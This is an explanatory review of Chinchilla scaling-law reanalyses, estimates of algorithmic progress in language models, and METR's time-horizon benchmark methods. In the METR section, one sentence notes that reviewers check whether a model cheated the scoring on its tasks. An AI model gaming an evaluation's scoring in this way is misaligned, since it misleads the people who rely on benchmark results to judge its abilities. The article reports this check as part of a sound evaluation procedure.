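The chart that Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI used has one point for each training run. A point's horizontal position shows the compute, its vertical position the number of parameters, and its colour the loss. The number of tokens follows from compute and parameters. The PDF stored the chart as a list of shapes with coordinates rather than as pixels. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the file to SVG, a text format for such graphics, and wrote a program to read each point's position and colour. They recovered 245 runs.

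The recovered numbers have two main sources of error. The vertical axis has no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that each value was level with the middle of its printed label. The colour scale has only 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" leaves five runs out of its main fit because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. These models had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Including them makes the estimate of B very imprecise (12,530, with a standard error of 61,650) but hardly changes the recommended ratio, which becomes 25.6 tokens per parameter instead of about 20.

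### How the refit differs

The table compares the coefficients printed in the 2022 paper, the more precise values from comments in the paper's public source files, and the refit to 240 runs. The last row applies each set to Chinchilla's compute budget.

| | Printed | Source files | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
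| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

Besiroglu and colleagues report that the published law implies a ratio of about 70, which is between the two values in the table. Either way, the developers' own formula implies that Chinchilla was trained on far too little data. The refit removes this contradiction and agrees with Approaches 1 and 2, which both supported a ratio of about 20.

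The two laws predict similar losses for Chinchilla itself, 1.92 from the source-file coefficients and 1.97 from the refit. Limited data accounts for 0.14 of the loss in the published law but only 0.08 in the refit, which is why the published law's recommended token count is so much higher. A formula can therefore predict a particular model's loss quite well and still be a poor guide to how many tokens to use for the next one.

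### Rounding and an early stop

Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 matters because β is an exponent on a very large number. For a model trained on 10^11 tokens, the rounding multiplies the data term by (10^11)^0.0049 = 10^0.0539 ≈ 1.13. The term is therefore 13% too high, at 0.34 instead of 0.30, and this error is several times larger than the imprecision of the colour scale.

The second problem was that the fitting stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimiser that adjusts the coefficients step by step and stops when further steps make too little difference. They minimised the average error over all runs instead of the sum. Both have their minimum at the same coefficients, but with 400 runs the average, and every improvement in it, is 400 times smaller. The errors were already tiny, because a run whose loss the formula misses by 1% adds only about 0.00001 to the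 sum. Improvements in the average therefore fell below the optimiser's stopping threshold before it reached the best fit.

Rounding accounts for most of the poor fit. Restoring the missing digits closes 87% of the gap between the printed coefficients and the refit, measured on the log-likelihood scale that Besiroglu and colleagues used to compare fits. However, it only lowers the recommended ratio from 93 to 59, so most of the error in that ratio comes from the early stop.

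The optimiser's early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% confidence interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for a, the exponent for model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random from their 240, with repeats allowed. They got a standard error of 0.018, which makes the interval about 0.046 wide instead of 0.001. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 46 times narrower would take about 2,100 times as many runs, or roughly 510,000. Besiroglu and colleagues round 46 up to 50 and get 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. They used the same kind of resampling, but the optimiser stopped near its starting point each time, so every refit gave almost the same answer.

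Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 paper, confirmed that averaging had caused the early stop and the narrow intervals. The confirmation matters because Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed only some of the runs, and errors in their reconstruction could also have explained the poor fit.

Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that had already relied on the faulty coefficients, including one on the trade-off between training and inference compute, one on the carbon footprint of training, and several of Epoch AI's own. They published their reconstructed data and code so others could check the refit.

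### A check of the reconstruction

Derek Jones, who writes about data in software engineering, repeated the extraction directly from the PDF within two weeks. He reports in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Shape of Code, 2024) that his compute values matched Epoch AI's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. Jones used two reference points on the vertical axis, the top of the chart at 100 billion parameters and a dashed line that seemed to mark 40 billion. He concluded that Epoch AI had misjudged where the axis labels were.

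Jones then refitted the formula with his own model sizes. Estimates from resampling changed as follows.

| | Epoch AI's model sizes | Jones's model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.80 (0.03) |
| A | 482 (125) | 370 (148) |
| α | 0.35 (0.02) | 0.33 (0.02) |
| B | 2,085 (1,293) | 2,399 (1,152) |
| β | 0.37 (0.02) | 0.37 (0.02) |

Every change is within about one standard error, so the supposed mistake would have made little difference to the law.

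It probably wasn't a mistake, though. Besiroglu replied that the dashed line was at about 39.5 billion parameters, not 40 billion. Jones checked this against a second panel of the same chart, which has model size on its horizontal axis, and got 39.554 billion. Epoch AI's label positions give the same value. They put 100 billion at 26.872 and 10 billion at 124.290, so a line at 66.113 is 40.3% of the way from 100 billion down to 10 billion on a logarithmic scale, which is 39.55 billion.

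A 1% error in one reference point grew to about 10% because Jones's two points were close together at the top of the axis and most of the models were far below them. His model sizes are about 3% higher than Epoch AI's for a model with 10 billion parameters and 9% higher for one with 100 million. Jones added the explanation to his post but left the original claim of an error and the "corrected" coefficients in place, so someone skimming it could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

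The model sizes in the original paper are also ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from the dimensions listed in the original paper. Counts from a standard formula differed from the reported counts for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. The counts match for 44 models if each layer has five attention matrices instead of the usual four. Schaeffer and colleagues used Epoch AI's code to fit the law with the reported counts and both recalculated sets, and found a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

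They also distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor mainly changes A and leaves the exponents unchanged. Adding a constant to every count distorts the fit more, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones. In their tests, this moved α from 0.20 to 0.48.

### Why an earlier law gave different advice

The Chinchilla law contradicted a 2020 law by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI that had influenced the size of GPT-3. Under the 2020 law, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.88, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 7.6 times as large and use 1.3 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla law, both should grow about 3.2 times.

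Reanalysis couldn't settle this because the two teams had trained their models differently. For *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained new models with 5 million to 901 million parameters in over 900 runs. They started close to the 2020 setup and changed one thing at a time. These are their results on one of two datasets.

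| Setup | Exponent for model size | Best parameters at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Counting the last layer | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's output into predictions of the next token. Their compute estimates were therefore about 10% too low for the largest models and about 90% too low for the smallest, so model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really did.

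Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Small models needed fewer tokens than that in total, so they had to train for too long to finish it. The batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, was also too large for small models, which made only a few hundred updates.

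Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, that the 2020 runs didn't lower the learning rate on a schedule suited to their length. Porian and colleagues found that this made little difference, and their final setup matches the Chinchilla law without any learning rate decay. Results on the second dataset were similar, with a final exponent of 0.518.

The experiment is convincing about the direction of each effect but less so about its exact size, which could depend on the order of the changes. The last column extrapolates to Chinchilla's compute, about 23,000 times the largest budget in the experiment, so the close match between 77 billion and Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters is partly luck. In a separate study that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, Pearce and Song attributed much of the disagreement to the 2020 paper's exclusion of embedding parameters, which represent the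 input tokens. The two explanations overlap, since both involve undercounting that is worst in small models.

### What scaling-law papers report

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, examined 51 papers on scaling laws to see whether a reader could reproduce them.

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with fitted numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
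| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

In the text, Li and colleagues report code for 19 of 42 papers, without explaining why the total is not 51. That is 45% of the 42 papers, or 37% of all 51. Both shares are low for a field in which a fit can depend on a single line of code.

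They propose a four-part checklist. The first part covers the formula and its variables. The second covers model training, including the number of models, their sizes and how researchers counted parameters and FLOP. The third covers how researchers collected the results, such as which checkpoints they used. The fourth covers the fitting method, including the error measure, the optimiser and its starting values. The checklist also includes code and checkpoints.

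According to Li and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues reported their optimiser, error measure, settings and starting values, but this written description was not enough to expose the Chinchilla error. Code would have shown whether they summed or averaged, and data would have let readers notice the poor fit without reconstructing a chart.

Li and colleagues also refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs from different starting points. When they started the optimiser from the published coefficients, they got nearly the same law. When they tried 4,500 starting points and kept the best result, they got a better fit and a different law. Someone who started from the published values for convenience could therefore have wrongly concluded that the refit confirmed them.

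### Later reanalyses

A later test supports the method of reading data from charts. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, used it to recover training runs from a chart in Meta's Llama 3 paper. When they repeated Meta's analysis on the recovered data, they got an exponent of 0.5368, which matches Meta's published 0.537 to three decimal places.

Their main finding is that Approach 2, which many laboratories prefer because it is simple, gets the best model size slightly wrong even with perfect data, unless α and β are equal. For each compute budget, the analyst plots loss against the logarithm of model size, fits a parabola and takes its lowest point as the best size. The error arises because the true curve isn't a parabola. For the published Chinchilla law, it is 0.3% when the models range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% when they range from a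 sixteenth to 16 times that size.

Approach 2 can do worse on real data, because researchers don't always centre their experiments on the best model size. Czech and colleagues estimate that it would have wasted 6.5% of the compute for the largest Llama 3 model. They put the cost at $1.4 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 50% utilisation. The cost would be about $2.8 million at the H100's 16-bit peak speed, so they appear to have used the 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. On Chinchilla data, they put the waste at 37.9%, or 12.5% after removing unsuitable runs. The approaches therefore agree less closely than one would expect from their shared figure of 20 tokens per parameter.

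Another reanalysis, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), compares the formula itself with two flexible statistical methods, kernel regression and a neural network, on the reconstructed runs. Both methods predicted held-out runs more accurately than the formula did. This is a good reason to prefer them within the range of the data, but most people use a scaling law to predict the results of much larger runs, and the comparison doesn't test that.

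Predictions of that kind are very uncertain even if the formula is right. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the Approach 3 method to four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. It searched for other coefficients that fitted the same data at least as well, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this range comes from imperfect optimisation, because the standard method had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. A finer search usually narrows the range, but in a synthetic example two fits within 1% of the best still differed 75-fold.

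The original Chinchilla results still appear to be unpublished. Mlodozeniec and Frei worked on their study at Google DeepMind, the successor to the laboratory that ran the experiments, but they used the points that Epoch AI had read off the chart.

Checking is much easier when researchers share their results. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues studied how best to train a model when text is scarce and the same data has to be used several times. They built on coefficients from the Chinchilla work and recommended smaller models trained for more epochs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) shows that these coefficients didn't suit the 2023 models, partly because the two teams had split text into tokens differently. Refitting the formula to 29 runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had shared gave a near-perfect fit and changed the recommendation to larger models trained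 for fewer epochs.

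## Algorithmic progress in language models

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models relies almost entirely on results published by others. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, but people often quote it as a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. Researchers who have since trained old designs again found far smaller gains in small models.

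### An estimate from published results

The team collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next token in Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, or in one of two collections of Wikipedia articles. Researchers have used these texts for many years, so the scores of old and new models are comparable. The team excluded the roughly 40% of models that lacked a usable score, a date, a parameter count or a dataset size, which left 231. For the main fit, they also used no more than three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

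They then adapted the Chinchilla formula so that parameters (N) and training tokens (D) both become more effective every year:

L = E + A/(N × e^(pt))^α + B/(D × e^(qt))^β

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly rates at which the efficiency of parameter and data use improves, respectively. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln(2)/(p + q) years.

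The team compared about 90 versions of this formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The version they chose explains about 91% of the variation in the left-out losses. Several others did almost as well, and pooling the ten best gives a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation for 2014 to 2023. Over exactly nine years, halving the required compute every 8.4 months gives a 7,400-fold gain, and halving it every 7.8 months gives about 15,000-fold. A 22,000-fold gain requires the faster rate for almost nine and a half years. The ends of the main interval for the halving time give gains of 190-fold and 17 million-fold over nine years, so the total is much less certain than its two significant figures suggest. The team also reported that their data did not directly show a gain of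 even 10,000-fold.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" attributes more of the progress to larger models and more data than to better methods. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, it attributes 81% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 19% to efficiency. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, it attributes only 7% to efficiency.

### Why published results can mislead

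In the published record, newer models have both better methods and more compute. For example, nobody trained a 2012 network with as much compute as GPT-3. An analyst therefore has to infer how much methods and compute each contributed to performance. "Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024) does this with a formula that treats all models from the same year as having equally good methods.

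Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can bias the result. Developers use different methods and decide how much to spend after seeing how well those methods work in small experiments. The problem is easiest to see if loss depends only on data and can fall to zero.

Suppose that the amount of data doubles h times a year and that better methods double its effectiveness g times a year. Loss then falls each year as if data had doubled g + h times. The analyst can observe this fall but not how it divides between data and methods. To find out, the analyst compares models from the same year that used different amounts of data. If developers with twice as much data also tend to have methods that are 2^r times as effective, doubling the data will seem to do the work of 1 + r doublings. The analyst will therefore estimate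 the rate of progress as

estimated g = (g + h)/(1 + r) − h

For example, let g and h both be 1, so the true halving time of the data requirement is 12 months. If r is 0.25, meaning that developers with twice the data have methods about 19% better, the estimated halving time is 20 months. If r is −0.25, the estimate is 7.2 months.

r could plausibly be positive or negative. Companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, which would make r positive and the estimate of progress too low. But a company with better methods may not need as much data to beat its rivals, which would make r negative and the estimate too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and quality gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%. The exact numbers depend on his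 assumption about how much quality varies between developers.

### The ninefold correction

Whitfill also roughly estimated the actual bias. The data exponent β was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, including the refit of the Chinchilla data, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so using 0.37 would divide the estimate by about nine. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument and said the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

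The correction applies to the yearly rate. If it were correct for total compute, the halving time would be more than six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would fall to about threefold.

Selection bias of that size is very hard to believe. An exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.37 implies that r is −0.89, so developers with twice as much data would have methods only about half as effective. The bias would also affect the estimated improvement over time, as Whitfill's appendix shows, but the ninefold figure leaves this out. Including it would mean that methods had been getting worse unless training datasets grew by less than about 12% a year, and they almost certainly grew faster than that.

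A more likely explanation is that the two exponents measure different things. The 2024 team set E, the loss that no amount of data can remove, to zero because they couldn't estimate it from their data. The Chinchilla formula includes E, so its exponent applies only to the part of the loss that more data can reduce. For Chinchilla, that part is 0.08 out of a total loss of 1.97. Doubling the data would lower the total by just under 1%, which corresponds to an exponent of little more than 0.01 for the loss as a whole. An exponent of 0.04 in a formula without E is therefore weak evidence of bias. Whitfill's general warning still stands, and he suggests running experiments in which the researcher chooses both the method and the compute.

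### Old components in small models

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran such an experiment for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in 2025 and since revised. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase to match the improvement's effect.

They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and ran ablations, in which they changed one component back to an older version and retrained the model. They compared the compute each version needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

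| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedule | Under 1.05 |

They also reverted several components at once. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 predicts a combined gain of 3.55x, but they measured 1.33x. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7x gain over the LSTM, but they measured 7.9x. They attribute these gaps to the fact that an old part can work worse in a modern design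 than in its original one, so testing changes separately exaggerates their value.

The size of this effect depends on the method of comparison. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted through many training runs. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report 2.7 and 5.9 from individual training curves, which imply that the early transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 2.2. Multiplying that by 3.55 predicts a total of 7.8, but the measured total is 5.9. Multiplication therefore overstates the total by a factor of 1.3 with individual curves, compared with 2.7 with fitted lines.

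Both methods show modest gains at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that improvements they didn't test, such as better data and tokenisers, would multiply the gain by less than ten, for a total below 100-fold. The measured 7.9-fold gain alone is more than twice the threefold total that the ninefold correction would allow.

### A gain that grows with scale

The next question was whether larger models benefit more. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted these curves to the rest:

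transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)

Ten times the compute cuts the transformer's remaining loss by 19%. The LSTM needs about 24 times the compute (10^(0.093/0.067)) for the same cut, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. Gundlach and colleagues report a 7.9-fold advantage at a total loss of 5.3 and a 29-fold advantage at 4.4.

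The figure of 29 probably required extending the LSTM's fitted curve by almost a factor of ten in compute, even though both numbers describe small models. According to that curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 10^17 FLOP.

In the same experiment, the gains from changes made since 2017 did not appear to depend much on scale. A transformer without four of these changes had an exponent of 0.089, so the gain from those four rises by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute.

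The LSTM results could also reflect less careful tuning. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They did tune the learning rate separately for each design and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version they used.

### From 29 million parameters to 2023

To estimate progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the compute of notable models from that year. Even GPT-3, from 2020, used over a million times as much compute as the largest run in the experiment.

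| Source of gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 | Fitted curves, extended |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7 | Calculation from scaling laws |
| Everything else | 2.6 | Small ablations and published estimates |
| Total | 3,360 | |

A small error in the slope of either curve has a large effect at this distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes the estimate of 22,000.

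The second row of the table has a different weakness, because it assumes that developers had followed OpenAI's 2020 scaling law and uses the coefficients printed in the Chinchilla paper, which the refit had shown were wrong. At 10^23 FLOP, the paper's full formula gives a gain of 7.4, while its simplified version for large budgets gives 3.0. With the refitted coefficients, the full formula gives 4.0. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the slopes.

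Gundlach and colleagues say that they can account for most of the efficiency gains in the 2024 study. This is true only on a logarithmic scale, where their 3,360-fold gain is 81% of the way from 1 to the study's 22,000-fold gain. The periods also differ, since their estimate starts in 2012 and the 2024 study's in 2014. If compute requirements had halved every 8.4 months for all eleven years from 2012, the gain would have been about 54,000-fold, or 16 times their estimate. The yearly gains are closer, at 2.7-fold for that halving time and 2.1-fold for their estimate.

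### Progress relative to which model

When a gain grows with scale, whether there appears to be any progress can depend on the reference model. Suppose a company trains a transformer, and five years later trains the same design with 10,000 times more compute. Its methods haven't improved since the earlier transformer, but its advantage over an LSTM has grown about 36-fold, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that advantage by 2.4.

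Gundlach and colleagues calculated in the first version of their paper that the advantage of successive modern models over LSTMs would grow by 63% a year if compute continued to rise at its usual pace. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models had a constant twofold advantage. The 63% growth therefore depends on using LSTMs as the baseline, and it would be badly misleading as a measure of how fast researchers find better methods.

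Most of the gain over LSTMs exists only at large scale, so the 22,000-fold figure doesn't mean that small developers can use modern methods to match a 2014 model with 1/22,000 of its compute. The 2024 team had given the same warning, and the results for small models in the MIT experiment support it.

### Two versions and some borrowed figures

The MIT paper's own totals changed when its authors revised it.

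| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest LSTM (million parameters) | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Transformer's advantage at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Transformer's advantage at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Part that depends on scale | 2,700 | About 1,300 |

The measured advantage rose at both levels of loss, but the total fell by half. In the new results, the advantage grows slightly more slowly with scale, and the long extrapolation magnifies that difference. The estimated gain from balancing parameters and data also fell, from nearly tenfold in the first version, although that earlier figure was for 2025 instead of 2023.

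*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 27 October 2026) still quotes the old total of 6,930, along with 2,700 for the scale-dependent part. It cites the MIT paper without saying which version. Tadepalli may have taken the numbers before the current version came out, which was no earlier than 8 September 2026, the date of a podcast that version cites. The change makes little difference here because Tadepalli uses only the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale. That part is the total divided by the scale-dependent part, or about 2.6 in both versions. Calculations that use the totals would differ by a factor of two between versions, and a reader would need the version number to see why.

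Other figures have changed meaning as researchers cited them. Gundlach and colleagues state that the 2024 study attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which they present as close to their own figure of 77 for 2017 levels of compute. The study's own estimate was 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. It mentions a 61-fold gain only as an example, citing Hernandez and Brown's doubtful estimate for translation, so the apparent agreement comes from a misattributed figure.

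The MIT paper also gives the total of 22,000 and then reports that Whitfill's correction may reduce progress "by about an order of magnitude". Dividing the total by ten would lower the yearly rate by only 23%, but Whitfill's argument was about dividing the yearly rate by nine.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test, and the 2024 study excluded improvements that developers make after pre-training. Later studies use scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which capture some of those improvements.

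Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken all the same tests, so the researchers gave each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating. They chose the ratings that best predicted the scores, much as Elo ratings predict results between players. To separate methods from compute, they then assumed that

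capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of LLaMA models, which Meta trained in several sizes with the same recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. With an average k of 0.168, compute requirements fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% interval |
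|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The benchmark scores are the same in every row. A lower k means that compute accounts for less of the improvement, so more of it is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the estimate would be four- to fivefold a year. Each family has only four models, so there is very little data even for choosing between four and five.

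Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how scores depend on training compute, release period and developer, and found that progress shared across the field was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The first and last release periods are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

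Most of the models in the sample are versions of just 211 base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The coefficients published by Mertens and colleagues show that the result also depends heavily on which models are included. In the table, the gain is 10^(a/b), where a is the coefficient for the last period and b is the coefficient for compute.

| Models included | Number | Gain from shared progress | Approximate gain per year |
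|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 51 | 11 |

The gains in the second and third rows are statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Even in the full sample, the whole 7.5-fold gain appears between the first and middle periods, with none afterwards. These numbers can't support a precise yearly rate.

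Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model that scored at least 15% after an adjustment for guessing. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The 50-fold decline ends with Minitron 4B, which NVIDIA made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training it further. The compute figure for Minitron 4B appears to cover only the further training, so it leaves out most of the compute used to produce the model. Ho and colleagues excluded models of this kind when they estimated progress.

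Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their top model, GPT-4.5, has an assumed training compute of 10^27.6 FLOP, based on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That is about 60 times Epoch AI's lower estimate and six times the upper end of its higher estimate. By the published coefficients, GPT-4.5 scored as if it had used about a quarter of the assumed compute, which could mean that the model was inefficient or that the assumed compute was too high. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on such estimates and still found that scaling was the main source of progress at the frontier.

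### Disagreements over data and over reference models

| Study and basis | Approximate gain per year |
|---|---|
| 2024 study, published results since 2012 | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, against an LSTM at 2023 compute | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, against an LSTM in small models | 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, average of three LLaMA families | 6 |
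| Mertens and colleagues, all models | 3.5 |

The three rates from Gundlach and colleagues come from the same experiments but use different reference models and scales, so better data wouldn't remove the differences between them. The spread from 4-fold to 20-fold in the LLaMA table also comes from the choice of reference, although larger model families would show whether the low k for LLaMA 3.1 was due to chance.

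The disagreements within Mertens and colleagues' work are mostly about data, such as which developers to count, whose compute estimates to trust, and whether a small model's compute total should include that of the larger model it was derived from. Researchers could settle many of these with better records. The higher rates estimated from benchmarks don't contradict the 2024 estimate, because they cover a different period and include gains from training after the initial run.

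The choice of reference can affect conclusions about questions the original experiments didn't address. Tadepalli asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without more compute. One requirement in Tadepalli's model is that efficiency grows faster than research effort. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, including the 1.1-fold yearly rate from the MIT experiments, and gets a ratio of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. Using the MIT team's full 3,360-fold gain instead would raise the ratio to about 1.19. The lower rate suits this question better, because gains that appear only when compute grows aren't available when compute is fixed.

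## Benchmark records of frontier models

Estimates of progress in recent models depend on benchmark scores recorded in different years, with different prompts, tools and grading methods. Anyone who builds a history from these scores has to decide which are comparable, and decide again whenever a harder test replaces one that has become too easy. Two widely used series handle this differently. METR tests models itself on a single set of tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks, many run by other people.

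### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person needs, so the horizon reflects how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them.

The first version of METR's time-horizon estimates, from March 2025, used 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some were very short tasks that METR wrote so that it could include models from before 2023. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. For the other tasks, it used estimates or times from quality checks.

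METR tests a model by connecting it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps. METR adjusts the scaffold on a few practice tasks, then has the model attempt each real task six times. Reviewers check whether the model cheated the scoring in any run. These procedures have varied over the years. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per task and a common scaffold that METR modified slightly for OpenAI's o1 models.

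METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is roughly 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

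### A new set of tasks changes the trend

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR removed 15 tasks from its test suite, changed 53 and added 73, bringing the total to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

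METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the original series. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR's comparison gives both the original and the new estimates for seven models.

| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Revised horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
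| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

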